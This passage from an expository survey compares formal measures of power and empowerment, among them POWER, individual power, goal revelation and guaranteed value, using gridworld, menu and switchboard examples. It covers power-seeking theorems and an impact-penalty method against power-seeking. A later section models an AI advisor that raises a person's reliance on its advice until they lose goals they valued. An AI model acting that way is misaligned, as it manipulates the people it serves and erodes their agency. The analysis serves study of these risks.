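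A small deterministic case study in the paper contains two states with the same empowerment. The environment consists of states A, B, C and D, plus a dead end. At A the agent can stay or go to B, but from B it has to return to A. At C it can stay or go to D, and at D it can stay or return to C. The table uses rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Start | States reachable at any horizon | Empowerment | POWER | POWER if γ = 0.9 | Three-step paths |
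|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 1 | 0 bits | 1/2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 1 bit | (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ) | 0.59 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 | 0.67 | 8 |

After any number of steps, the agent can be in either of two states, whether it started at A or at C. But an agent that prefers B can be there only every other step, while one that prefers D can go there and stay.

Two environments can also have equal numbers of reachable states when only one of them lets the first choice restrict the next. Suppose a diner eats a starter and then a main course, and the sensor detects the current dish. On the set menu, fish follows soup and pie follows salad. À la carte, either starter can go with either main course. Both menus offer two dishes at each step, so both give 1 bit at each horizon. But a diner who likes soup and pie can have both only à la carte. If the pleasure from each dish is an independent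 random number between 0 and 1, the best available meal is worth 1.33 on average à la carte and 1.23 on the set menu.

One repair is to use the capacity from actions to whole trajectories, described earlier. Over three steps, it is 3 bits at C and 2.32 bits at A. It is 2 bits for the à la carte menu and 1 bit for the set menu. This ranks the cases correctly, but most of the trajectories it counts are useless to an agent with fixed rewards. Turner and colleagues point out that no reward function makes it uniquely best to keep alternating between two states like C and D. At C the agent needs only two plans: to stay, or to move to D and stay there.

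### What a count implies about POWER

Counts do put limits on POWER. Suppose an agent at s can be sure of reaching any one of L states after n steps, and can then stay there. Suppose also that M states are possible at any time after it leaves the start. With independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1,

$$\gamma^{\,n-1}\,\frac{L}{L+1} \;\le\; \mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) \;\le\; \frac{M}{M+1}.$$

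The lower limit holds because the agent can go to the best of the L states and stay there. It then receives that state's reward from step n onwards, and those steps have a total weight of γⁿ⁻¹. The upper limit holds because no step can give more reward than the best of the M states. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that POWER can't exceed the average of the highest reward in the world, and that it equals this average if the agent can reach any state in one step and stay there.

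These limits often don't determine which of two states has more power. In the closed 5 × 5 room with γ = 0.9, the lower limit is 0.84 at the centre, which has 13 cells within two steps, and 0.77 at a corner, which has 6. The upper limit is 0.96 for both, because the agent can eventually reach all 25 cells from anywhere.

The difference in POWER between the two starting points approaches zero as the agent becomes more patient, with γ close to 1. Turner and colleagues prove that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of two states differs by at most 1 − γ if an agent can move from either state to the other in one step. The corner is four moves from the centre, so their values differ by at most 0.4 when γ is 0.9, and by at most 0.004 when γ is 0.999. A POWER map of a room therefore flattens for a patient agent, much as an empowerment map does at a long horizon.

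### The distribution over rewards

POWER depends on the chosen rewards, and a contrived choice can reverse any ranking of states. Turner and colleagues note that if the only possible reward is for being in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER.

Turner and colleagues reply that such choices are in the minority. Suppose some reward function makes A more valuable than C. If A and B swap rewards with C and D, the agent at C can do everything it could previously do at A, so C becomes the more valuable state. Every reward function that favours A therefore has a partner that favours C, but not every one that favours C has a partner that favours A, because C offers something extra. They prove that for most distributions, at every discount rate, the POWER of C is at least as high as that of A.

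Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, finds this inadequate and cites David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney, critics of such theorems who argue that the results depend mainly on the assumed distribution over rewards. The exchange argument is valid, but it shows that A is usually worse only if one gives a reward function and its partner the same weight. This treats the states as interchangeable, which a person with particular goals has no reason to do.

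Oberman also objects that POWER doesn't separate the ability to change outcomes from good luck. An agent in the dead end has no choices, but its POWER is still 1/2 because the one remaining state has an average reward of 1/2. Adding 1 to every reward raises POWER by 1 everywhere without giving the agent any new options.

Oberman offers an alternative that needs no distribution, extending the containment test to whole futures. One situation gives at least as much power as another if the agent can produce in the first every future it can produce in the second. Unlocking a door while leaving everything else the same passes this test, because it adds futures and removes none. Empowerment, POWER and any other measure that never falls when futures are added will agree with this ranking. But the test leaves many pairs of situations unranked. In Oberman's example, a wealthy person who can't leave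 the house and a poor person who can travel each have an advantage that the other lacks.

Arbitrary rewards can still be useful. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) trains agents to do a task while penalising them for changing how well they could do on other, auxiliary rewards. Turner reports that the agents behaved cautiously and effectively in small gridworlds, even with randomly generated auxiliary rewards. This supports using random rewards to guard against side effects, which is different from using them to measure how much power a given person has.

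### When the goals are known

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure that starts from a list of goals. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed this measure, which they call *individual power*:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

The sum runs over the goals on the list, and C(s, g) is the probability that the person would attain goal g from s if they pursued it. A discounted version gives less weight to late success. The exponent ζ is at least 1, and a larger value weights reliable success on one goal more heavily relative to moderate chances on several.

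The count of reachable states is a special case of the sum over goals. In a deterministic world where "be in state s after n steps" is a goal for every state s, a competent person attains each reachable goal with certainty and none of the others. The sum then equals the number of reachable states, and its logarithm is both individual power and n-step empowerment. The two measures differ when most states aren't anyone's goal.

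Ruiz-Serra and colleagues build such a world. A person stands in a hub surrounded by four rooms, and each of the four possible goals is to enter a particular room. The hub also has seven switches. The person can try to enter a room, flip one switch, or wait. A robot decides which controls work. Under one policy, the switches work and the rooms stay shut. Under the other, the switches are frozen and the person can enter any room but can't leave it.

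| After three steps | Only the switches work | Only the rooms open |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct paths | 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 |
| Capacity to the whole path | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Distinct end states | 64 | 5 |
| Empowerment over the end state | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Goals the person can attain | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

With working switches, the person can flip one of seven switches or wait, so each step has eight distinguishable results. With open rooms, a path is either entering a particular room at a particular step or waiting throughout. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the capacities over whole paths, but the reversal also holds when only end states are counted. In three steps, the person can leave any set of up to three switches flipped, which gives 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 arrangements, while the open rooms give five locations. Even after one step, the switches give 8 states and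 the rooms give 5.

A robot that tried to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore keep the rooms shut. Adding switches can make the margin arbitrarily large, because it raises the board's score without helping the person attain their goals.

POWER gives the same wrong ranking if its rewards favour no state over another. When every combination of location and switch settings has an independent reward, a very patient person can choose the best of 128 switch settings, worth 0.992 on average, while the best of five locations in the open rooms is worth only 0.833. If the rewards depend only on location, the switches are worth 0.5 and the rooms 0.833, which is the right ranking.

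A defender of empowerment could make the corresponding change to the sensor, so that it reports only the person's location. The switches then give 0 bits and the open rooms 2.32. As with the prisoner's shades of grey, this works only by building a preference into the sensor. The defender could also reply that the person may later find a use for the switches. Individual power would not include that use, since it depends on a fixed list of goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that they don't consider goals outside it.

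### Why attaining goals requires empowerment

The reverse implication is much safer: someone who can reliably attain many different goals must have high empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this through an intermediate quantity, *goal revelation*, which is the mutual information between the goal a person is pursuing and the path that results. It measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. Their result is a chain of inequalities:

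$$\text{attainment floor} \;\le\; \text{goal revelation} \;\le\; \text{information from actions to path} \;\le\; \text{empowerment}.$$

The floor comes from considering an observer who sees which goal the person attained and guesses that it was the intended one. If people usually attain what they pursue, the observer is usually right, so the path must carry information about the goal. Fano's inequality, which earlier gave a lower limit on empowerment in noisy worlds, converts the success rate into a floor in bits, which rises with individual power.

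The middle inequality holds because a person's goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The last inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over ways of behaving, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them. Empowerment here is the closed-loop capacity to the whole path.

This lower bound on empowerment assumes that all goals are equally likely beforehand and that no path attains two of them. The theorem also assumes that everyone can see the state and that the robot reacts only to the present state, without access to the person's goal. Under these conditions, a person who attains each of four goals with probability 0.9 must have at least 1.37 bits of empowerment. If success is certain, the minimum is 2 bits. A low empowerment value can therefore show that someone lacks the means to attain many separate goals, even though a high value can't show that they have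 them.

Information about a goal doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose a person has two goals, and a working interface delivers the intended one 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the two buttons and the person goes on pressing as before, the interface delivers the wrong goal 90% of the time and never the intended one, but an observer still learns 0.9 bits about what the person wanted.

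Swapping the buttons doesn't change empowerment, as with the earlier switch that always does the opposite of its label. But individual power drops, because it is calculated as if the person keeps pursuing each goal in the same way. Which measure is more useful depends on whether the person can find out about the swap.

### Random noisy worlds

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in cases less contrived than the board and the swapped buttons. They used the 50,000 random noisy channels mentioned earlier, one for each state of 1,000 environments with 50 states each. Every state had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and a program drew each action's outcome probabilities at random. All five outcomes were goals, and the simulated person always chose the action most likely to achieve the current goal.

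Goal revelation averaged 0.497 bits and the attainment floor averaged 0.274 bits, compared with the 0.585 bits of empowerment given earlier. The chain of inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as it had to. Every outcome was possible in every state, so counting possible outcomes could not have ranked the states.

The researchers then compared how the measures ranked the 50 states of each environment. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of states that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

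| Measures compared | Average rank correlation | Pairs in the same order | Same best state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | 88% | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and attainment floor | 0.619 | 81% | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and attainment floor | 0.581 | 79% | not reported |

The last row is the closest test of whether empowerment tracks the power to attain goals, because the attainment floor puts states in the same order as individual power. Empowerment orders about four in five pairs of states the same way. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one only 2% of the time, so the agreement on the best state is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they liken it to a coin flip. The state with the highest goal revelation was, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

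The rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell from 0.863 in worlds with three outcomes and four actions to 0.700 in worlds with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The researchers point out that the design favours agreement between the two measures, because every outcome is a goal and no buttons are swapped. Adding useless outcomes or swapped buttons could eliminate that agreement.

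### Adapting to a reward that comes later

Some agents have to prepare before they know their task. In 2013, Salge and colleagues suggested that seeking empowerment would help artificial agents with a wide range of goals. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this for worlds with finitely many states. An agent starts with a set of ready-made skills. Each state's reward is then drawn independently from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, and the agent learns all the rewards and picks the skill with the highest average reward. If one treats all states alike, the variance of each reward equals the number of states, so that splitting each state in two doesn't change the distribution of returns.

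Write J for the average reward of the best skill, and I for the mutual information between the choice of skill and the final state, in nats. Then

$$J \;\ge\; \frac{I}{c\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx \frac{I}{2}, \qquad c \approx 0.8.$$

The proof has two steps. First, if the skills lead to different distributions over final states, their average rewards differ, so choosing the best skill after seeing the rewards brings a gain. Second, the skills can't carry much information about the final state unless those distributions differ. When the skills achieve the channel capacity, the mutual information I between skill and final state is the empowerment of the starting state.

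The argument depends only on the distributions over final states, so it also applies to fixed action sequences in a deterministic world. The next table assumes that there are exactly K final states and that the agent can choose any of them.

| Final states | Average reward of the best one | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 13 | 6.01 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 25.1 | 2.28 |

The guarantee becomes looser as the number of states grows, and Ji and colleagues found the same in small test worlds. The guarantee was tighter when actions had more reliable effects.

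A guaranteed minimum doesn't imply that the state with more empowerment is better. Ji and colleagues give an example with noise. From the first state, an agent can reach either of two targets with certainty, so its empowerment is 1 bit. From the second, it can aim at any of three targets, but it hits the intended one with probability 23/30 and each of the others with probability 7/60, so its empowerment is only 0.57 bits. But the average reward after adapting is higher from the second state (0.95) than from the first (0.80).

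Part of this difference comes from the scaling, since rewards vary more in the example with three targets. If both states belong to one world with the same spread of rewards, the averages become 0.55 and 0.56 standard deviations, and the reversal disappears. It returns if the agent hits its target 80% of the time, which gives the second state 0.66 bits and an average of 0.59. The reversal requires noise, because in a deterministic world with such rewards, the best of a larger number of states is always worth more on average.

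The link between reachable states and power is even weaker in continuous worlds. Suppose an agent can reliably place a needle at any of 1,024 points within a millimetre of a mark, which gives 10 bits of empowerment. If the reward changes smoothly, by at most one unit per metre, the best and worst points differ by at most 0.002 units. Ji and colleagues prove that any number of distinguishable outcomes can fit into an arbitrarily small region, so empowerment can grow without limit while the choice among them makes almost no difference to the reward. A coarser sensor would lower the count, but its resolution would have to match the distances over which the reward changes.

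The guarantee also weakens if rewards vary more in some directions than in others. Ji and colleagues show that it shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation in the direction where rewards vary least. At the extreme, it can vanish even when the agent has many options. For example, someone in an empty theatre can choose among a thousand seats, but the choice gains her nothing if her enjoyment depends only on the play. The switchboard case is similar because its rewards depend only on location.

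### What a person can still secure

A fall in empowerment doesn't show which goals someone has lost. Oberman raises this problem in a preprint about an AI system that can only give advice. In the model, a person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they had planned. The advisor can raise ε over time by encouraging reliance. Oberman wants a measure whose decrease equals the person's loss, which is the difference between what they could attain at the start and what they attain now. He rejects empowerment because its decrease doesn't equal that loss.

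In its smallest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task that they value and an easy one. In one case, the advisor always recommends the easy task, and a sensor reports which task the person did.

| Share of choices that follow the advice | Possible results | Empowerment per choice | Success if the person wants the hard task | Success if the person wants the easy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
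| 0% | 2 | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 2 | 0.76 bits | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.32 bits | 50% | 100% |
| 100% | 1 | 0 bits | 0% | 100% |

Empowerment correctly falls as the advisor gains influence, while the number of possible results stays the same until the person has no influence left. But an empowerment of 0.76 bits corresponds to a 10% loss for a person who wants the hard task and no loss for one who wants the easy task.

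Oberman instead measures the value a person can guarantee by their own plan, whatever the advisor says. One can compute this value for every utility function. Oberman proves that if the advisor can recommend anything the person might do anyway, more influence never raises the guaranteed value under any of them. But to express the size of the loss as one number, Oberman has to choose a utility function, and uses the one the person had at the start. The model doesn't cover advice that changes what the person wants, or skills that fade from disuse.

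### What each measure needs to be told

All these measures need a model of how actions change the world. They differ in how much else the researcher has to supply.

| Measure | What else the researcher supplies | What it then gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Count of reachable end states | A sensor and a horizon | How many different final results the agent can choose among in a deterministic world |
| Capacity to whole paths | A sensor and a horizon | Whether early choices restrict later ones |
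| Containment of futures | Nothing about goals | Which situation is at least as good for every goal, where one contains the other |
| POWER | A discount rate and a distribution over rewards | The average result of acting optimally under those rewards |
| Individual power | A list of goals and a model of how the person pursues them | How reliably this person can attain the listed goals |
| Guaranteed value | The person's utility function and what others could do | How much of what the person values they can secure by themselves |
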